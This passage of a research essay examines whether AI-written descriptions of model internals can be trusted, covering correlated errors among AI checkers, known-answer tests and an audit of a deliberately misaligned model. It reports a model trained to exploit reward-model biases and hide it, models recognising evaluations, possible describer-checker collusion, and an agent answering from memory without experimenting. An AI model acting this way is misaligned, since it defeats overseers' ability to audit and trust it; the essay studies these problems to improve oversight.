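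When two experts disagree, a novice can also ask which one other experts agree with and how they rate each of the two. For a concept humans lack, the other experts would have to be more AI systems, so this evidence is useful only if they make different mistakes.

Another kind of evidence is bias. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports with drug-company sponsors. A reader can take this into account without understanding cancer. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is what its training rewarded. Training rewards natural language autoencoders for reconstruction, which false details barely affect, so we have reason to discount the details in their descriptions.

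Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. A novice can use it, Goldman argues, because an answer the novice cannot check at first may become checkable later. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to check. Likewise, someone who could not diagnose a broken air conditioner can tell that it works after the repair. If an expert keeps getting such answers right when there were thousands of possibilities, luck is a poor explanation.

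Descriptions of alien concepts can also have observable consequences. For example, a describer might predict that a feature will be active on the third and eighth of ten new passages, or that suppressing it will stop the target model from refusing a certain request. Anyone can check these predictions by running the model. People may even learn to make such predictions themselves, as the chess grandmasters partly did with AlphaZero's moves.

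So people can partly test the describer. They can't compare its description with the concept, but they can compare the description's predictions with what happens. This leaves two gaps. Several descriptions may make the same predictions on every case tried so far, as "A" and "A and B" nearly did on random passages. And a good record on familiar features, where researchers know the answers, may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

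It may take expertise to judge how far a track record carries over from one area to another. A patient can see that a doctor has cured many infections but may not know whether that is a good reason to trust the doctor about a rare blood disease. Goldman calls the novice's situation "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", and that seems right here too.

### Moving trust to something simpler

Moving trust from one system to another is worthwhile if the second deserves more of it. Mathematicians do this when they use a proof assistant, software for writing proofs in a formal language. A small program at its core checks each step against fixed rules. If it accepts a proof, it does not matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI found the proof. People still have to trust the small program, but experts can read all of it, and it has checked many unrelated proofs. People also have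 to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, which the program cannot do.

Some parts of checking a description are simple, such as running the target model and computing a score. But applying the description requires having the concept, and the language model that does this is usually no simpler than the one that wrote the description. The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder, for example, is also a large network.

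Researchers could remove the language model from a prediction test by writing the description as a program, like the motifs in Press and Golubev's work on chess. If the program predicted a feature's activity on new and difficult inputs, people would need to trust only the computer and the choice of inputs. However, the chess motifs explained little of Stockfish's preferences, and most concepts in language are much harder to write as code than "has two bishops". A program that captured an alien concept might also be so long that nobody could learn anything by reading it.

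### Partial trust

The argument also treats trust as all or nothing, when a checker that nobody has verified can still provide some evidence. Suppose a description has a 50% chance of being right, and that the checker accepts every right description and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts this one, the chance that the description is right rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the checker is useless and accepts everything. The chance that it accepts a wrong description is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, and its approval raises the description's chance of being right to

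0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.44) = 69%

This gain is smaller, but people did not have to verify the checker to get it. They did have to estimate how likely the checker is to be useless. If that probability were 90% instead of 30%, approval would raise the chance only from 50% to 52%. For a concept nobody holds, people may have little basis for choosing between those figures.

### Is checking easier than describing?

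A checker might deserve more trust than a describer because its task is easier. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Similarly, a describer has to find a good phrase among a huge number of possibilities, while a checker only has to apply the phrase it receives.

But checking is not always easier, even for strong models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. Models then had to predict which of two proposals a researcher had scored higher. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. None of the others did clearly better than chance. The team estimated that experienced researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal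 77% of the time.

Baig and colleagues found that showing a model the same two proposals in the opposite order changed its stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at the highest.

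In this case, an AI system could write proposals that other AI systems could not rank well, though people also found them hard to rank. The 77% applies to confident judgements that researchers had discussed with a colleague, on pairs with a clear gap in scores. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had given a considered opinion, because the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search.

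Checking a description also differs from ranking research proposals, because researchers can test a description's predictions by running the target model but have no such test for which of two proposals is better. *TASTE* is therefore most relevant to the judgements that remain after testing, such as whether a description misses something important or which of two descriptions with similar scores is closer to the truth. With an alien concept, people would have to leave many of these judgements to the checker.

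### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

Using a second checker seems an obvious way to catch the first one's mistakes. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same ones. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of errors, meaning that it accepts 20% of wrong descriptions. The chance that both accept a wrong description is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each one misses, here 0.2, and r is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, r is 0 and the answer is 0.04, or 4%. If r is 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. The table also shows how likely a description is to be right once both checkers accept it, if it started at 50% and both accept every right description.

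| Correlation between misses | Wrong descriptions that both accept | Chance of being right after both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 83% |

One checker's approval raised the chance to 83%. A fully correlated second checker leaves it at 83%, and a half-correlated one raises it about half as much as an independent one would.

Adding more checkers may not help much either. Suppose every checker misses the same ninth of wrong descriptions, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. Each checker then misses 20% overall, and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Ten such checkers would together miss 11% of wrong descriptions, whereas ten fully independent checkers with the same 20% miss rate would together miss about one in ten million. A description that replaces an alien concept with a familiar idea could easily be in the ninth that every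 checker misses, because all checkers trained on human text have the familiar idea.

Goldman makes the same point about human experts. Someone who believes whatever a guru believes adds nothing to the guru's testimony, however many such followers there are. A follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time may add nothing either. The second person's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(second agrees | first is right) > P(second agrees | first is wrong)

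In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that agreement between people who are not independent can count for more than Goldman allows. This may justify relying on agreement in some cases, but not when the checker approves the describer's mistakes as readily as its correct descriptions.

Goldman also denies that we should assume experts are independent until we learn otherwise, since experts in one field often share influences. AI systems do too, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's output. If a describer and a checker both had reason to mislead people, they might also coordinate, and their agreement would be little evidence that the description is accurate.

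### Better models, more similar errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure called CAPA that allows for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. For example, if two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3%. If they actually agreed on 80% of the questions, their CAPA would be (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model gives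 to every option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and they found that harder questions had only a slight effect.

They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because the similar models were often accurate too, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate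 on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). A checker can therefore favour the describer even if the two are different models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
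|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

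When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high because they shared some of its mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the grader's own answer was wrong. A checker could likewise underrate a describer that understands an alien concept better than it does.

These figures may overstate the problem. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and if an answer key contains errors, two models that both find the true answer will count as making the same mistake. That would affect the most accurate models most, since they make few other errors. Both studies also tested models that are now old, using exam-style questions instead of descriptions of features.

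*TIGER* (2026) had three AI systems and two PhD researchers rate research ideas, then trained a separate model to predict each rater's preferences. A model trained on one AI system's ratings predicted another's preferences 76% to 91% of the time, but predicted the two researchers' only 46% to 67% of the time. A model trained on either researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. This shows that the AI systems had similar taste, but not necessarily that they made similar mistakes, since nobody knew which ideas were better. Still, it suggests that the combined judgement of several current AI systems may be worth less than that of the same number of independent judges.

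### Reading another family's activations

Choosing a checker as different from the describer as possible is the obvious remedy, but a very different checker may be unable to read the target model at all. Li and colleagues tested this by using the LIT method to train two verbalizers to read activations from Llama. One verbalizer was a Llama model and the other was Ministral, a model from the company Mistral. The table shows their accuracy on activations from layer 15, along with Ministral's accuracy when it received the text instead of the activations.

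| Question | Llama reading Llama | Ministral reading Llama | Ministral given the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Constellation a star is in | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

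The Llama verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84, averaged over the first 15 layers, while Ministral scored between 0.00 and 0.20 at layer 15. Ministral could answer many of the questions from the text, so it failed because it had not learned to extract the relevant information from another model's activations, not because it lacked knowledge. Patchscopes, the method with no trained verbalizer, did badly at layer 15 whichever model read the activations, so its results give little evidence either way.

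A checker that resembles the target is more likely to be able to read its concepts, but also more likely to repeat the describer's mistakes. A checker from another model family may make different mistakes but be unable to read the concept. Natural language autoencoders are an extreme case of resemblance, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target. This makes the reconstructor well placed to interpret the verbalizer's descriptions, but a poor independent check on them.

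The dilemma is less severe for checkers that predict a feature's activity from a description. They read English instead of activations, so a checker from any model family can attempt the task. However, a checker with very different concepts may misapply the description.

### Could better training help?

Li and colleagues tried only one pair of models, in one direction and at one layer, and they say that reading activations across model families needs more work. Better training might well raise Ministral's scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite research showing that different models' embeddings can be translated into each other and that many models have similar activations at similar depths, but they cite it as a possible explanation for why models make the same errors. If translation is easy because models represent the world in the same way, a checker that can read another family's activations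 may be less independent than it looks.

The checker's training data also matters. If researchers train it to imitate the first verbalizer's descriptions, it will learn the verbalizer's mistakes and become like one of Goldman's followers. They could instead train it on facts about the text or the target's behaviour that they can establish without the verbalizer. This is safer, but it covers only facts that people already know how to state.

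Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that one model can learn from another without becoming a copy of it. They trained larger models on the answers of smaller, specialised ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The small model got some questions right that the large model got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the large model got 42% of these questions right, so it evidently learned something that the true answers had not taught it. The large models also gained more when their mistakes beforehand were less like the small model's.

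However, the large models often answered new questions as they would have before. A checker that keeps some of its own habits is less likely to repeat all of the describer's errors, but it may also fail to learn the alien concept. These were ordinary tasks with known answers, so an alien concept may not transfer as well.

Researchers could also vary the evidence instead of the model. Goldman thinks a second expert's agreement counts as further evidence if it comes from a separate experiment, or from testing the first expert's reasons against new objections. One copy of a model could describe an activation while another, without seeing the description, suppresses the feature and records how the target model's behaviour changes. If the first copy misread the activation, the result could contradict its description. Neither copy could choose the result, though both might overlook the same useful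 experiments.

Researchers can measure how much any of this reduces the correlation between a describer's and a checker's errors only if they know which descriptions are wrong. They can tell for familiar features, but for a concept humans lack, they would first need the correct description.

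## Testing describers where the answer is known

In a known-answer test, researchers try a describer on a case whose correct description they already have, often because they built it in, so they can tell whether the describer is wrong. One reply to the trust objection is to run many such tests, find out how often the describer is right, and rely on it to that extent where nobody knows the answer. The last step assumes that the unknown cases are enough like the test cases, an assumption physicists also argued over in the 1970s.

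### Calibrating a gravitational-wave detector

Einstein's theory of gravity predicts gravitational waves, which are so weak that they are hard to measure. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with a large aluminium bar that should vibrate as they pass. The bar registered about seven peaks a day. Six other experiments found nothing, but Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

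The sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. Feiten sets out the argument in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth. A good detector gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether the waves are there. The trust objection has the same structure. A good describer is one that describes alien concepts correctly, but nobody knows what the correct descriptions are.

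The usual solution is calibration, in which scientists test an instrument on a substitute signal they already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths in light. Before using it on an unfamiliar substance, a physicist can check that it reproduces the well-known spectrum of hydrogen.

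Allan Franklin, who co-wrote the entry, argues that calibration helped physicists reach a reasoned verdict against Weber. The critics sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and picked them up. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. Weber had also reported matching signals from two detectors in data that were actually taken four hours apart and so should not have matched.

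Collins did not think calibration could settle the matter. Calibration assumes a "near identity" between the effects of the substitute signal and the unknown one. That assumption usually seems too obvious to mention, but here it was open to dispute. Weber believed his analysis was better at detecting gravitational waves, so he took its failure on short pulses to show that the waves were not short pulses. Another researcher objected that an electrical pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar, and tried to make a closer substitute by rotating a small bar.

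Franklin accepts that the question deserves an answer, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* he calls the Weber case atypical. He says the substitute is clearly good enough in most experiments, and where there is doubt, physicists work hard to show that it is. Weber's critics, for example, searched for longer pulses and ran his preferred analysis on their own data, and they still found no waves.

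If Franklin is right, known-answer tests can justify trust in a describer, but only if researchers can show that the test cases are good substitutes for concepts humans lack.

### Functions and circuits with built-in answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests describers on more than 2,000 small functions written to stand in for parts of a neural network. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange the letters of a word, and some use a language model to follow a rule such as "give the country's capital, except for countries in Asia". The describer can't read a function's code, so it has to choose inputs, look at the outputs and work out the rule. The best describer, an agent that used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

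Scores depended heavily on the scoring method. For functions on words, a second model read GPT-4's description of a function and picked which of three input–output pairs fitted it. The other two pairs came from different functions. GPT-4 scored 82%. When Schwettmann and colleagues instead ran code that GPT-4 had written to reproduce the function, and required exactly the right output, GPT-4 scored 23%.

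For example, one of the functions reverses a word and then changes "a" to "b", so "apple" becomes "elppb". Someone who had only the description "reverses the word" could easily pick that pair out of three, but code that only reversed words would fail on every word containing an "a". As with the earlier A-and-B feature, a description can pass the easier test even if it leaves out a condition.

The GPT-4 agent also had trouble finding informative inputs. It tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. On functions that respond to a topic, it succeeded 56% of the time without help and 89% when it started with ten examples, only two of which were on the topic. The examples came from lists that people had compiled. Nobody could compile such a list for an alien concept, although researchers could search for inputs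 that make a feature active.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and these functions were not parts of a trained network. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 84 small networks with built-in circuits. Each network began as a short program written by a person, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A compiler turned the program into a network, and further training made the weights look more natural while preserving each component's job. The researchers therefore knew the right answer for all 163 components.

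Their agent examined one component at a time, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by intervening on the network. It then put the component into one of five categories, wrote a short description of it, and explained what the whole circuit did. Two AI judges scored each description from 0 to 1, and the lower score counted. Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on ten components of a natural circuit, which Llama 3 8b uses to add three numbers. They worked out reference answers for that circuit through their own experiments, and people judged the descriptions.

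| Model running the agent | Right category | Description score | Right about the whole circuit | Natural circuit: correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The last column is more worrying, because Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the built circuits but got only one of the ten components of the natural circuit right. It often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it. One circuit is a small sample, but the result shows that success on built circuits may not carry over to natural ones, even when both do familiar tasks like counting and adding.

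A describer can also pass a known-answer test without studying the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified the circuit's task about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent running on the same Claude model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network.

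### Repeating published findings

Researchers can also test a describer on real networks that people have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used six such explanations from earlier research. The best known explains how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It assigns different roles to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end.

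The researchers built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its hypotheses, making about 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then judged which published description the agent's answer matched. The agent often agreed with the human experts, but it did no better overall than a simpler method in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

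In some cases the published answer was doubtful. One attention head in a small Pythia model had been described in published work as a "previous token" head, meaning that it draws mainly on the token just before the current one. When the researchers tested it on 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A describer that reported this accurately would lose marks for contradicting the published answer.

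Claude also had at least one of the answers in advance. When the researchers asked it about the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, it listed individual heads and their roles without running any experiments. They could easily have missed this, because while analysing the circuit Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions did not use the published terms, and it still made mistakes.

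To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, they gradually corrupted its evidence:

results shown = (1 − α) × real results + α × shuffled results

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once the noise level, α, passed 0.7, so Claude was evidently using the experiments. If it had used only its memory, its accuracy would have stayed the same as α rose from 0 to 1. At lower noise levels, its accuracy barely changed. This could be because Claude was relying on memory, or because the pattern was strong enough to remain visible through the noise.

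Built circuits reduce this problem because most of them are not the subject of a famous paper. Khan and colleagues left out the two that performed the Mary and John task. Published findings are a poor substitute for alien concepts in particular, because a describer may remember a published answer but cannot have read about a concept that nobody has written about.

### Swapping weights between components

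The researchers behind *Pitfalls* also proposed a test that needs no human description. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it draws on and another that determines what information it passes along. The researchers gave one head's weights to the other, one set at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions of the next token changed:

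distance = ½ × (√J₁ + √J₂)

J₁ is the change from swapping the first set of weights, and J₂ is the change from swapping the second. Each is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical.

The agent had sorted the heads of each circuit into groups with the same function. To score a grouping, the researchers calculated a silhouette for each head and averaged them:

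silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75. A negative score means the head behaves more like another group than its own.

Across five of the tasks, random groupings had average scores between −0.28 and −0.18, and the human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings had average scores between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts'. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts'. This agreement gives some reason to trust the test where there are no experts to compare with.

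This test could work for alien concepts, because it could show that two heads do the same job even if nobody can say what the job is. But it scores only the grouping. If the agent swapped the descriptions of two groups, those descriptions would be wrong and the score would be the same. The test also covers only attention heads.

### An audit with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a known-answer test that is closer to a real safety audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. The study supposedly found that all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the target to exploit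 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

An AI auditor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of the target's odd habits, such as adding chocolate. It had to establish that the target knew these habits matched documented errors in reward models; listing the habits was not enough.

Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the describer that learns by rebuilding activations from text, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias.

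The text used to train the NLA did not include the invented documents. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study before its own training began. It may have read the idea of reward-model bias from the audited model's activations. Or it may have read only "chocolate in a recipe" and added the rest from what it had already learned, much as some verbalizers reported facts about invented people that only the verbalizers had learned.

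An auditor may not mind which of these happened, since both lead to the planted motive. But the difference matters if the audit is meant to show how well the verbalizer reads activations. Repeating the audit with a verbalizer that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations.

The secret-word test by Torrielli and colleagues avoids this problem, because the verbalizers had learned to read only the original models and could not have remembered which word a copy was hiding. For alien concepts, though, an auditor would have a good reason to build the verbalizer from a copy of the target, since that gives it the best chance of describing them. This would also make it harder to tell whether the verbalizer is reading or remembering.

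Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used some knowledge of the answer when they set up the audit. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. When evaluating other Claude models, they had chosen a layer two-thirds of the way through. In this audit, descriptions from NLAs trained at that depth mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to read.

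Most of the audits failed even with this advantage, so an auditor who finds nothing has learned very little. Dingeto's artificial marketplace scenes give a more exact estimate of what verbalizers leave out. A probe recovered some details from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but verbalizers with standard training stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

### Predicting which way a belief will move

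Sometimes researchers can't build in an answer but can predict how it should change. Nobody can directly observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the situation in three ways that should raise or lower its suspicion, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match.

The researchers took the NLA's descriptions at 50 random points in each response, and an AI grader decided whether each description referred to a test. A transcript counted as "aware" if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

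They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. In ordinary conversations on Claude's website it was below 1%. The grader flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions at Anthropic, both about designing evaluations.

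These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. A transcript is flagged if any one of its 50 descriptions is, so rare mistakes can produce a high rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions at random, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of transcripts. The low rate in ordinary use shows that false alarms were much rarer than that, but the researchers still recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

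Second, they steered the model. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a similar prompt that did not, then added or subtracted that difference as the model worked. Across six evaluations, adding the difference always raised measured awareness, and subtracting it always lowered measured awareness.

They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

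Šekrst and Geld, who are otherwise critical of NLAs, accept these results as corroboration. But two of the manipulations changed the text the target model was reading. A verbalizer that recovered a multiple-choice question from the activation might infer on its own that the text was an exam, even if the target model had not.

Steering is better evidence, because the prompt stays the same and the researchers add a known signal, as Weber's critics did with their pulses. But Collins's objection applies here too, because the signal came from a prompt that announced a test, and a suspicion the model forms by itself may look different. The researchers also added the signal at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may just have picked up what they put in.

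One evaluation gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model wrote that the scenario might be a test more often than the NLA's descriptions did, so the NLA missed something the model had stated outright. One reason is that the NLA described only 50 points in a response thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right next to the model's statement, the descriptions did not mention a test.

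This method needs less knowledge than planting an answer, since researchers only have to predict whether a change should strengthen or weaken the concept. But they could predict this only because they understand what a test is and what makes one look realistic. They would not know which changes should strengthen a concept humans lack.

### From familiar answers to alien concepts

In all these tests, people could write down the answer or at least understand it. *FIND*'s functions are short scripts, the built circuits come from short programs, and the planted motive is described in an invented paper written in English. Alien concepts differ from the test cases in this respect, so Collins's question about near identity applies to all these tests.

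Suppose a describer is right about 90% of familiar cases. Its skill may carry over to alien concepts, so that it is right 90% of the time there too, or it may not, so that it is right only 10% of the time. If t is the chance that the skill carries over, the chance that its description of an alien concept is right is

0.9t + 0.1(1 − t)

which is 50% if t is one half. Increasing the number of familiar tests from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the standard error of the 90% figure from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but it would tell us nothing more about t.

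We have some grounds for estimating t. A describer has to extract information from the target and then put it into words. The first step may well carry over to alien concepts, because an activation that encodes one is still a list of numbers from the same layer of the same model. Similarly, hydrogen is a good test of a spectrometer because light from an unknown substance is still light. The second step is much less likely to carry over, because alien concepts, unlike familiar ones, don't already have words. Tests with secret words or planted motives mostly measure the first step.

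Khan and colleagues also found that Gemini's skill did not carry over from small built circuits to a natural one, although people understood both. This suggests we should expect an even bigger drop when the concept is unfamiliar.

Known-answer tests are a good way to rule out bad describers, but they cannot show that a good one will succeed with concepts humans lack. If a describer invents details or misses a planted motive when the answer is easy to express, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the answer is hard to express.

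### Planting a rule with no short description

A better substitute for an alien concept would be a rule that people can't put into a short phrase. Such rules are common. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to sort 1,000 passages into two groups, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows at most 10⁸⁰ descriptions of 20 words. Even if a description has to sort only 90% of the passages correctly, fewer than one rule in 10⁷⁹ has an adequate description of that length.

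Almost all of these rules would be useless for a test, because they are arbitrary lists with no pattern that extends to new passages. The planted rule has to be regular enough for a network to learn from examples, but too irregular to capture in a short phrase. A small network with random weights could provide such a rule by taking in several properties of a passage and outputting yes or no. Researchers could then train the target to behave differently in the two cases, for example by answering in one sentence for one and at greater length for the other.

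The describer would study the target and convey the rule in any form, such as a long description, a program, or a new word with examples. A student that had never seen the rule, a person or another AI, would use this material to predict the target's behaviour on new prompts. The researchers could find the right answer for any prompt by running the small network, even if they didn't understand the rule.

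Collins agrees that the regress is easy to break when everyone accepts the same sign of success. His example is a type of laser that could vaporise concrete, so it was always clear whether one was working. Correct predictions about new prompts could serve as such a sign here.

Many of the prompts would need to be ones where the nearest familiar description gives the wrong answer. Otherwise, a describer could do well by describing an ordinary idea instead of the planted rule. The researchers could give one group of students that familiar description and another group the describer's material. If the second group did clearly better, the describer must have conveyed something that the familiar description left out.

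Existing experiments contain parts of this design. *FIND*'s code test checks a description only by its predictions, although the test's rules are ones people can state. The fall from 82% to 23% suggests that such a check would be much harder for describers to pass than the usual comparison of descriptions. The other part is a concept that nobody has put into words. Hewitt and colleagues had one in their word for "likely" answers, but they did not test whether a describer could explain it to anyone.

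Researchers could learn most by testing describers on rules that take five words to state, then fifty, then five hundred or more. If accuracy declined slowly as the rules got longer, they would have some basis for estimating t. If it fell sharply as soon as no familiar phrase was available, they would know not to rely on the describer for alien concepts. They could also count how often the describer reported that it could not describe a rule, and how often it confidently substituted a familiar one. Because they would know which descriptions led to wrong predictions, they could measure whether a checker made the same mistakes as the describer.

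The planted rules would be imperfect substitutes. Failing to find a short phrase doesn't prove that none exists, as the feature for conceptual parallelism showed. A rule from a random network may also be harder to explain than a concept a model learned because it was useful, since a useful concept is probably connected to other things the model has learned.

Researchers could also test a describer that lacks a concept, as people do. They could train it on text with every mention of some concept that people know, such as chess forks or sarcasm, removed, and then ask it to describe a target model that uses the concept. People could judge the description because they know the concept. Removing a concept completely would be difficult, because related words would still give clues to it. But if people could recognise the missing concept from the description, that would be direct evidence that a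 describer can explain an idea absent from its training text.
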